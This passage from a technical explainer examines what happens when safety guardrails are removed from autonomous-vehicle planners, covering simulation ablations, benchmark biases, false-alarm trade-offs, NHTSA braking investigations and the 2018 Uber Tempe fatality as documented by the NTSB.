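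*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a larger effect on the same benchmark with a different learned planner, SparseDriveV2. Removing a rule-based verifier raised average collisions per route almost fivefold, from 0.095 to 0.445. The share of successful routes also rose, from 60.0% to 63.4%, because the verifier could reject a dangerous trajectory but could not supply a good alternative. The unguarded planner would therefore look better if judged by success rate alone.

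The same work groups the failures by scenario type and traces some of them to their source. Many collisions with pedestrians and animals happened because the system failed to detect them, so these were not strictly planning errors. In other scenarios, the planner could not find a way around a fixed obstruction. This grouping helps in deciding what to repair, but it does not establish the cause of each failure.

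### How other road users change the result

Simulated drivers can be more helpful or more rigid than real ones. In SafetyNet's test, another vehicle could brake for the car but could not steer around it. A human driver might do either, or might not be looking. If simulated drivers brake more reliably than real ones, they hide some of the planner's errors, as a guardrail does. Replayed traffic has the opposite problem because it cannot react at all, so Phan-Minh and colleagues count only collisions with vehicles in front.

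The nuPlan tests of Mosaic used traffic that follows a simple rule for keeping its distance. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this kind of traffic with learned drivers that can also swerve and change lanes, which reversed the ranking of two planners on a set of difficult scenarios. The hand-written PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while the learned Diffusion Planner rose from 68.83 to 75.70. According to *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner scores 90 on a standard set of scenarios when the traffic is replayed from recordings, but 83 when it follows the rule.

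Changing only the traffic moved these scores by about seven points, whereas removing Mosaic's verifier moved its score by 1.4. The planners and scenarios differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an ablation needs to be run with more than one kind of traffic before anyone relies on a small difference. Le Large and colleagues ran their ablation only with rule-following traffic.

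Crowding can matter even more. In the experiments with simulated robots described earlier, Gadipudi and colleagues removed the filter from a controller produced by one learning method. The controller then collided in 8.0% of episodes when there were three robots and in every episode when there were 16. The robots are much simpler than cars, but the result shows that a low failure rate without a guardrail in light traffic does not guarantee a low rate in dense traffic.

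### What perfect perception leaves out

nuPlan gives planners the positions of other road users directly, so they do not have to find them in camera images. A guardrail in such a test receives the same clean information. On the road, a pedestrian whom the sensors miss may be invisible to both. The simulation then makes the planner look safer than it is, and the guardrail look more effective.

SafetyNet's scenes contained the output of a real perception system, which is more realistic but has a similar gap. An obstacle that the sensors missed during the recording was presumably missing from the simulation too, so neither the planner nor the fallback layer could respond to it, and the simulator could not count a collision with it.

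*AutoAgent0* measured part of this effect. Giving its complete system the simulator's true information about the scene raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3% and reduced collisions from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. A test with perfect perception would have hidden the additional failures that occurred without it.

Another experiment separates planning errors from perception errors. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaces only the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end system, with hand-written ones. It tests them in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. The other 151 remain unexplained, since a hand-written planner can also make its own errors.

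Look's results also show that planner rankings under perfect perception carry over poorly to HUGSIM. The best hand-written planner in HUGSIM scored 41.8 there and 81.6 on nuPlan, while a simpler one scored 34.9 in HUGSIM and 90.0 on nuPlan.

Some guardrails rely on the planner's own view of the scene even when perception is realistic. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to VAD, an end-to-end system, in CARLA. The layer adjusts each trajectory and rejects versions that come too close to other road users, but it uses VAD's predictions of where they will go, so it will also miss a cyclist that VAD fails to detect.

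Without the layer, collisions over 220 routes rose only from 97 to 117. The shared predictions may be one reason for the small increase, but the car also covered less distance. The layer encourages the car to move forward as well as checking for danger, and without it average route completion fell from 71.51% to 55.69%. Relative to the distance completed, collisions rose by about 55%, compared with 21% in the raw count. Because this test removed the whole layer, it does not isolate the effect of the safety check.

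### Metrics that copy the guardrail's rules

An ablation can also exaggerate a guardrail's value if the test rewards exactly what the guardrail enforces. Motional's filter and its tailgating metric use the same limit of 1.5 metres to the vehicle ahead, so it is unsurprising that tailgating increased without the filter. The increase confirms that the filter works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the planner's driving was dangerous.

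SafetyNet's layer limits jerk, time to collision and headway, the same quantities used to define discomfort braking and close calls. The layer does not check for passiveness, which is the only measure in the table that was worse with the layer on. The verifier in *AutoAgent0* scores plans on a combination of collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress, much as driving benchmarks do. Le Large and colleagues likewise based Mosaic's scoring function on nuPlan's metrics.

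Metrics that compare a planner with the recorded human driver introduce a different bias. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that they penalise planners for not imitating people, regardless of how well the planners drive. For example, SafetyNet's passiveness measure counts a car as passive when it drives much more slowly than the human did, even if slowing down was the better decision.

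Collision counts are less vulnerable to this circularity. A guardrail acts on a prediction that two vehicles will touch, whereas the simulator records whether they did. A guardrail that brakes for imaginary dangers and misses real ones would therefore not reduce collisions. This makes the increases in collisions better evidence about the planners than the increases in tailgating or close calls, as long as the simulated traffic and perception are realistic enough.

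## Does the car drive more smoothly without its guardrails?

Whether a car drives more smoothly without its guardrails depends on the planner. The common claim is that removing them makes the ride smoother and failures rarer but more severe. This fits a capable planner held back by an overly sensitive braking rule, but if the planner is erratic, removing the guardrail lets through the worst movements it was filtering out. The claim also conflates two things passengers mean by a smooth ride.

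### Low jerk and steady progress

A smooth drive can mean one that doesn't jolt the passengers. Engineers measure jolts by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They usually count the moments when jerk passes a limit, because a few bad jolts barely change the average over hours of calm driving. Vitelli and colleagues set the limit for uncomfortable braking at −5 m/s³. A car that goes from a steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² within half a second counts as braking uncomfortably, because its average jerk is −6 m/s³. If the car takes a full second to brake that hard, its average jerk is −3 m/s³, which is within the limit. Other teams count the moments when acceleration itself passes a limit, which catches long, hard braking but can miss braking that starts suddenly.

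Driving smoothly can also mean making steady progress, without hesitating at an empty junction or crawling behind a parked van. The usual measures are passiveness and the distance covered in a fixed time. A parked car has no jerk, so a low jerk score means little without a measure of progress.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested a simple hand-written planner in the nuPlan simulator, whose score combines comfort, progress and collisions. Cutting the planner's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² lowered its score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54, presumably because the car accelerated too slowly to make much progress. Using a single target speed also worked poorly, leading to either aggressive driving or too little progress. They instead generated 15 candidate trajectories with different speeds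 and lane positions, and picked the best one at each moment. This and other changes raised the score to 92, so a planner can partly avoid the trade-off between caution and progress.

A guardrail can improve one kind of smoothness and worsen the other. In simulation, SafetyNet's fallback layer reduced discomfort braking but increased passiveness. Heim and colleagues measured a guardrail that worsened both kinds. To show that their optimiser makes many kinds of planner safer, they ran three planners through 1,602 simulated 30-second scenes taken from Motional's drives in Las Vegas. In one setting, the optimiser smoothed and followed the planner's trajectory but ignored obstacles. In another, it also had to keep the car within the road edges and clear of other road users. The figures below are averages per scene.

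| Planner | Obstacle limits | Front collisions | Acceleration violations | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (trained by imitation) | Off | 0.057 | 0.203 | 215 m |
| | On | 0.008 | 0.718 | 136 m |
| PPO (trained by reinforcement learning) | Off | 0.051 | 0.617 | 188 m |
| | On | 0.016 | 1.478 | 162 m |
| IDM (hand-written) | Off | 0.054 | 0.840 | 211 m |
| | On | 0.031 | 1.705 | 176 m |

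With the guardrails off, all three planners exceeded the comfort limit less often and drove farther, but hit the vehicle in front more often. Nearly all the change in comfort came from the guardrails for moving obstacles, since adding only the road-edge guardrails hardly changed the figures. Some of the extra distance doesn't reflect better driving, because a car that fails to stop for the vehicle ahead also drives farther.

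Heim and colleagues suspected that the optimiser had contradictory instructions, such as following an accelerating trajectory while braking for an obstacle. To test this, they kept the obstacle limits but dropped the instruction to match the planner's timing. Urban Driver then covered 183 metres per scene instead of 136, but its acceleration violations rose from 0.718 to 1.021, and the other two planners also drove less smoothly. So the conflict may explain the lost progress, but it does not explain the discomfort.

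In the team's closed-track tests, Urban Driver had about 26 acceleration violations per kilometre with the moving-obstacle limits off and 20 with the stricter version on. The raw counts, 7 and 27, are misleading because the car covered only 264 metres in the first condition and 1,327 in the second. With so little driving behind the first figure, the track result neither confirms nor refutes the simulation.

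### When removal makes the ride rougher

Switching off SafetyNet's layer made the simulated ride much rougher, whereas switching off Motional's obstacle limits made it gentler. Much of the difference is probably due to smoothing. Removing SafetyNet's layer also removed its comfort limits, so the car carried out almost every lurch the network planned, while Motional's optimiser kept smoothing the trajectory without the obstacle limits. A developer testing whether a braking rule makes the ride rougher should therefore keep the smoothing on both with and without the rule.

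The effect also depends on how well trained the planner is. Vitelli and colleagues found that discomfort braking without the guardrail fell as they trained the planner on more data. A guardrail should therefore add less comfort as the planner improves, until the guardrail's needless interventions are the main source of jolts. Removing it would then make the ride smoother, but SafetyNet's planner had not reached that stage after 300 hours of training data.

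### False alarms and missed hazards

A braking rule has to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose it estimates the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes, and brakes when that probability is above a threshold. A bridge's shadow and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night might both produce an estimate of 2%, in which case no threshold will make the car brake for the pedestrian but not for the shadow. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards, and lowering it does the reverse. At the extreme, switching the rule off eliminates its false alarms, but the car then avoids a hazard only if the planner does so unaided.

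The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. If a needless stop costs F and a missed hazard costs M, braking is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard, p, exceeds about 0.1%. Close to that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 stops would be needless, but braking would still be the right decision. Frequent false alarms alone therefore do not show that a braking rule is poorly set.

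A needless stop is also much more harmful when another vehicle is close behind. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a 2018 post on self-driving commentator Brad Templeton's blog, 4brad, suggests adjusting the threshold so that the car brakes for doubtful objects when nobody is behind it, but only for likely ones when someone is. In the formula, making F ten times larger raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 1%.

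In an invented example, a developer loosens a braking rule, which cuts false alarms from 50 to 5 per 1,000 miles but raises missed hazards from 2 to 20 per million miles. A car that drives 100 miles a day goes from five needless stops a day to one every two days, so its passengers notice the improvement on the first day. The same car goes from missing a hazard about once every 5,000 days to about once every 500 days.

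Over a million miles, the looser rule avoids 45,000 false alarms but misses 18 more hazards, or one for every 2,500 false alarms avoided. The change is worthwhile only if a missed hazard does less harm than 2,500 needless stops. If one in 2,500 needless stops causes a rear-end crash as bad as a missed hazard, the two rules are equally dangerous, and if more than one does, the cautious rule is more dangerous.

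### Why short tests favour removal

The same invented rates show what a developer would see in tests of different lengths, if errors occur independently.

| Chance of at least one | Original rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on a 20-mile ride | 63% | 10% |
| Missed hazard on a 20-mile ride | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| Missed hazard in a 1,000-mile test | 0.2% | 2% |

In the first 1,000 miles with the looser rule, the developer has a 98% chance of seeing only improvement. The car would have to drive about 150,000 miles to have a 95% chance of encountering even one missed hazard.

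An average can hide an increase in missed hazards even when the test is long enough to record them. A score that counted both kinds of error equally would improve by 90%, from 50.002 to 5.02 errors per 1,000 miles, even though missed hazards became ten times as common. The average score in the simulated test of Mosaic hid extra collisions in the same way.

Benchmarks are also short. The standard nuPlan set has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, which is less than five hours of driving, or about 70 miles at 15 miles per hour. Its designers chose particular types of scene, so it may have more hazards per mile than an ordinary commute, but it is far too small to reveal a failure that occurs once in 50,000 miles.

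Demonstration rides add a further bias, because the audience notices needless stops much more than missed hazards. 4brad observes that most people will forgive a car for one foolish stop, but not for three. They may not notice a missed hazard at all, because a good safety driver takes over before anything happens, and intervening is a normal part of the job. A team that tunes its car for such rides hears about every false alarm, while the safety driver hides the errors that looser braking rules cause.

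### Needless braking as a hazard

Over-cautious rules can be dangerous as well as uncomfortable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several cases of such braking on public roads. Those investigations examined possible defects and did not test cars with their guardrails removed.

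The clearest case involves Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by a fleet of 258 vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury. Zoox conceded in its recall filing that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The triggers included a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk and a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind, according to NHTSA's recall notice (2025). Braking hard in the second case makes a collision more likely. Early in the investigation, NHTSA had warned that the danger was greatest for people behind the car who could not anticipate the stop, Claims Journal reported.

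Zoox fixed the fault with a software update, and the regulator closed the case. As with Cruise's hard braking, the filings do not show whether a guardrail or the planner was responsible.

Automatic emergency braking is clearly a guardrail, although the vehicles in these cases had human drivers. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks and counts 347 reports that may involve false activation. Of these, 24 mention a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by five miles per hour. For Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. A separate NHTSA investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, also titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, lists 475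 reports among an estimated 295,125 vehicles, with three crashes and eight injuries.

The largest set of complaints suggests the opposite. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, into cars slowing without apparent reason while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. This braking was separate from automatic emergency braking. About 25,900 of the vehicles had a report, typically of losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. NHTSA identified no collisions and cited "a low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do.

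We can't calculate from these figures how often a needless stop causes a crash, and the invented example depends on that rate. About one in 14 of the Daimler reports involves a crash, and none of the Tesla reports do. People are presumably more likely to report a false alarm if it ended in a crash, and most of the others probably go unrecorded. The investigations establish that needless braking can injure people, but not that an over-cautious rule does more harm than a loose one.

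Developers can often reduce false alarms without missing more hazards if they improve detection and leave the threshold alone. Some of the Daimler trucks had another supplier's braking system, Wabco OnGuard, and NHTSA found a significantly lower rate of complaints about it in the same models and years. Tesla's complaint and field data partly matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. After software updates in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, although publicity had also affected the number of complaints. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a simpler fault in more than 6,000 trucks. A software error makes the radar system assume its sensor is further left than it is, so the truck may brake for objects in the next lane. Dealers can correct the error without making the brakes less sensitive.

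The US regulator and the car industry disagree about how far better detection can reduce false alarms. The regulator's 2024 rule on AEB required new cars to avoid any contact in a set of track tests. Carmakers and suppliers objected that this would force the brakes to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and so cause more false alarms. NHTSA (2024) replied that it did not expect false activation in well-designed systems. It cited its tests of six cars from the 2023 model year, one of which avoided contact with the vehicle ahead at least once in every required condition. But avoiding contact in a track test doesn't show how rarely a car brakes when it shouldn't. The agency has since postponed the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 because, as Land Line reports, the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The delay weakens the agency's earlier confidence, though the stated concern is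 whether cars can comply in time, not a measured rise in false alarms.

### What makes a failure ugly

An ugly failure does severe harm, gives little or no warning, and leaves a human too little time to respond. The conditions are separate. For example, a car may scrape a wheel on a kerb without warning, but this does little damage. In the typical Tesla complaint, the car braked suddenly, but the driver could override it and there was no collision, so the failure was unpleasant but not ugly. The Zoox collisions come much closer to being ugly, except that the person with too little time to respond was on the road behind the car. Guardrails can therefore cause ugly failures as well as prevent them.

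Missed hazards are especially likely to end badly because, unlike false alarms, they are not obvious at once. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian keeps going at the same speed, and for a moment a safety driver cannot tell it from a car that is about to brake.

A hypothetical example shows how much that moment matters. A car travels at 15 m/s (34 miles per hour) towards a pedestrian and can brake at 7 m/s², which stops it in 16 metres. An automatic system that brakes 1.5 seconds before the car would hit the pedestrian has 22.5 metres left and stops in time. If a safety driver realises at that same point that the car isn't going to brake, but needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the pedestrian at full speed. If the driver realises 2 seconds before the car would hit, the impact speed is about 11 m/s, and with 2.5 seconds it is about 4 m/s.

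## What happened when Uber suppressed emergency braking on public roads?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had programmed the car to hold back its hardest braking, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into it. This is the best-documented case of a developer suppressing cautious behaviour in a road test, but Uber's stated purpose was to reduce false alarms, not to find failures. The car also used separate stages to detect objects, predict their paths and plan its motion, rather than an end-to-end learned planner.

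The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's sensor data and video, and it does not assign blame.

### How the car held back its brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then began a one-second period that Uber called action suppression, during which it did not brake for the hazard but checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car did not alert the driver when the period began.

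If the hazard was still there afterwards and the driver had not acted, the car braked up to its limits when that could still prevent the collision. If braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe.

The jerk limit was as restrictive as the delay. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². If it brakes from 43 miles per hour within both limits, it travels about 40 metres before it stops. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres.

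Press reports often said Uber had "disabled" emergency braking. Brad Templeton objected to the word on 4brad because Uber may never have had emergency braking reliable enough to use. The NTSB describes a design that delayed and capped braking, which is less than full removal but still left the car unable to respond to a hazard it detected late.

Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, and this fear had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking.

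Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* reports how false alarms affected the people in the cars. Ryan Kelley, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, spent three hours in December 2017 in a car that braked hard for anyone walking on the pavement. He compared the braking to "a series of low-end collisions" and went home ill. A manager then rode in the car, felt the braking, and suspended the route until engineers had fixed the fault. Uber dismissed Kelley the next month and disputes parts of his story, but it doesn't appear to dispute the braking.

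### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mile-per-hour limit. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, on the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. The times and speeds below come from the car's records.

| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 | Radar detects a vehicle, not in the car's path |
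| 5.2 s | 45 | Lidar detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 s | 45 | The object becomes a vehicle, still predicted to stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 45 | The object becomes a bicycle, predicted to stay still, and then to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 | The object becomes unknown again, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
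| 1.2 s | 43 | The object becomes a bicycle in the car's lane; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 | The safety driver turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, but only for a planned right turn.

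The software detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it could not work out which way she was moving, so it relied on assumptions about each type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

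4brad argues that the software should have worked out that something was moving across the road into the car's lane, even without knowing what it was. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 metres ahead, and braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time.

The suppression's contribution is harder to estimate. When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, as hard as its own limits allowed, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak at first. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 miles per hour. These rough estimates from the recorded speeds assume that the brakes respond at once, and ignore the extra time Herzberg would have had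 to walk clear. They suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, but that relaxing the jerk limit as well could have made the crash much less severe.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted the driver when suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, but the final report places the alert at 0.2 seconds before impact. Templeton could think of no good reason for a car to detect a probable obstacle and not warn its driver. But even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react.

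### The Volvo brakes that were off

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90, which came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving but turned off automatically when Uber's software took control. This shutoff completely removed an independent guardrail, unlike action suppression.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off the Volvo systems. The Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one. Federal safety standards did not require the Volvo systems, so switching them off did not violate those standards.

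Volvo later simulated what its systems would have done. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle in 20 ways to cover the uncertainty about her movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down, even without stopping, gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

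Those results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The NTSB also lists the system as able to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 miles per hour and to slow the car by at most 28 miles per hour. Uber's car was going slightly faster than 43 when the brakes would have come on, and slowing by 28 would have left it at about 15, not below 10.

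Track tests support a more modest claim. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

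The warning might have helped as much as emergency braking. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to it would have had about 18 metres left and needed about 20 to stop fully. Uber's own software gave no comparable warning.

The NTSB found that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy" by deactivating the Volvo systems without replacing their full capabilities. In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system. Uber resolved the technical conflicts between the two before it returned to public roads nine months later, by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.

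### One driver in place of several protections

With braking suppressed and the Volvo systems off, Uber relied on the safety driver in every emergency the software could not handle within its limits. Company rules required drivers to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. On this trip, the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

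The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The driver had completed the same route 73 times while the car drove itself. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails.

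Uber had made driver distraction more likely by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording, and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change let Uber double the miles that two drivers could cover. The remaining driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to phone use.

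Uber had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, gave nine of them further training and dismissed the other nine. So it knew that some drivers used their phones, but it checked too rarely to know how many. A few days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed the project's leaders about safety drivers' poor behaviour and asked for a second person in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

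### Was the aim a smoother ride?

The NTSB repeats Uber's own explanation for action suppression, which is that the company feared false alarms. In November 2018, Business Insider published a different account based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The employees described pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to ride in a self-driving car around April 2018 and might otherwise have closed the project.

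In November 2017, according to this account, a product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks after that, they restored some of its ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard.

In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. The timing suggests that the planned ride may have mattered too. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort summarise the claim as being that the planned ride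 motivated the decision "in part". The two motives are compatible, since the same change would reduce the risk of rear-end crashes and please a passenger.

| Question | Official findings | Business Insider's sources |
|---|---|---|
| What did Uber change? | Delayed emergency braking by one second and limited its force | Turned off hard braking |
| Why? | Concern about false alarms, according to Uber | Safety, according to the engineers' email; a smoother demonstration ride, according to some employees |
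| Who would handle an emergency? | The safety driver | The safety driver |

The final report does not mention the demonstration ride. It records that Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so Uber did not want a smooth ride that winter for the sake of ordinary customers. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi later used those words to employees, but this was a general admission about the crash and does not establish Uber's motive.

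Templeton accepted the press account and also linked Uber's switch to a single safety driver with the planned demonstration. That link is less certain because the NTSB dates the switch to September and October 2017, before the product document. Templeton also argued that limiting hard braking in a prototype can be reasonable if the safety drivers are good, since a person who understands the road will usually brake earlier and more gently than the software. The engineers' plan also depended on good safety drivers, but Uber did not check that its drivers were good enough.

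### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

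The agency covered action suppression and the disabled Volvo systems in separate findings rather than naming them in the probable cause. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system in development will make errors. But it found that not using emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It argued that the danger of such limits depends on what other protections remain.

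The six recommendations follow from that argument. None of them forbids a developer to suppress braking or switch off a carmaker's safety system. They ask for someone outside the company to examine the whole test plan first:

- Two ask NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads, and to evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate.
- Two ask Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.
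- One asks the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
- One asks Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

These reviews would have filled a gap. At the time of the crash, Arizona required no application for tests with a driver in the car. IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's self-driving oversight committee had met only twice. NHTSA's self-assessments were voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, although California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. The day after the NTSB adopted its report, its chairman told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). In December, the NTSB (2019) sent out the recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days.

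### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. By then it had reversed or revised nearly every decision described above.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an emergency | No braking for one second | Brakes without a deliberate delay |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
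| Unavoidable collision | Slows gradually | Brakes as hard as its limits allow |
| Volvo warning and braking | Off | On |
| Object that changes classification | Loses its tracking history | Keeps it |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Assigned no goal | May be assigned the goal of crossing |
| People in the car | One | Two, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

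Uber shortened the action suppression delay in steps and checked the effect before eliminating it, which amounts to an ablation of the suppression. It then reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. That result doesn't show what would have happened if Uber had removed the delay from the old software at the old speed, because it had also improved its tracking and prediction, and the test speed had fallen to 25 miles per hour. Stopping from 25 takes less than a third of the distance needed at 45, and a slower car needs to brake hard less often.

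Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation confirms that the repairs addressed the fault, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle a hazard the engineers had not seen, because they already knew the case they had to solve.

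### Lessons for discovery tests

Herzberg would have been in the same danger if Uber had suppressed emergency braking to look for failures, because the car and the distracted driver would have been the same. A good purpose does not make a road test safer, so the developer has to provide other protection that works while the guardrail is off.

Uber relied on the safety driver to compensate for the suppressed braking, the missing Volvo system and the absent second person. Each change may have looked acceptable on its own, with an attentive driver as the backup, but a single lapse of attention removed the backup for all three. If an emergency had occurred at a random moment while the car was moving on this trip, there was about a one-in-three chance that the driver would have been looking down. That figure describes one person on one night, but anyone running a discovery test needs such a figure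 for their own drivers before turning a guardrail off.

The arrangement was also a poor way to find failures. The software discarded the tracking history well before any emergency, so engineers didn't need to suppress the brakes to find that fault. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Without putting anyone at risk, engineers could have replayed recordings of those encounters and compared each person's predicted path with the path they took. Simulation could have added variations, but a Business Insider source described Uber's simulation before the crash as "almost nonexistent". The company had hired a specialist to improve it only the month before.

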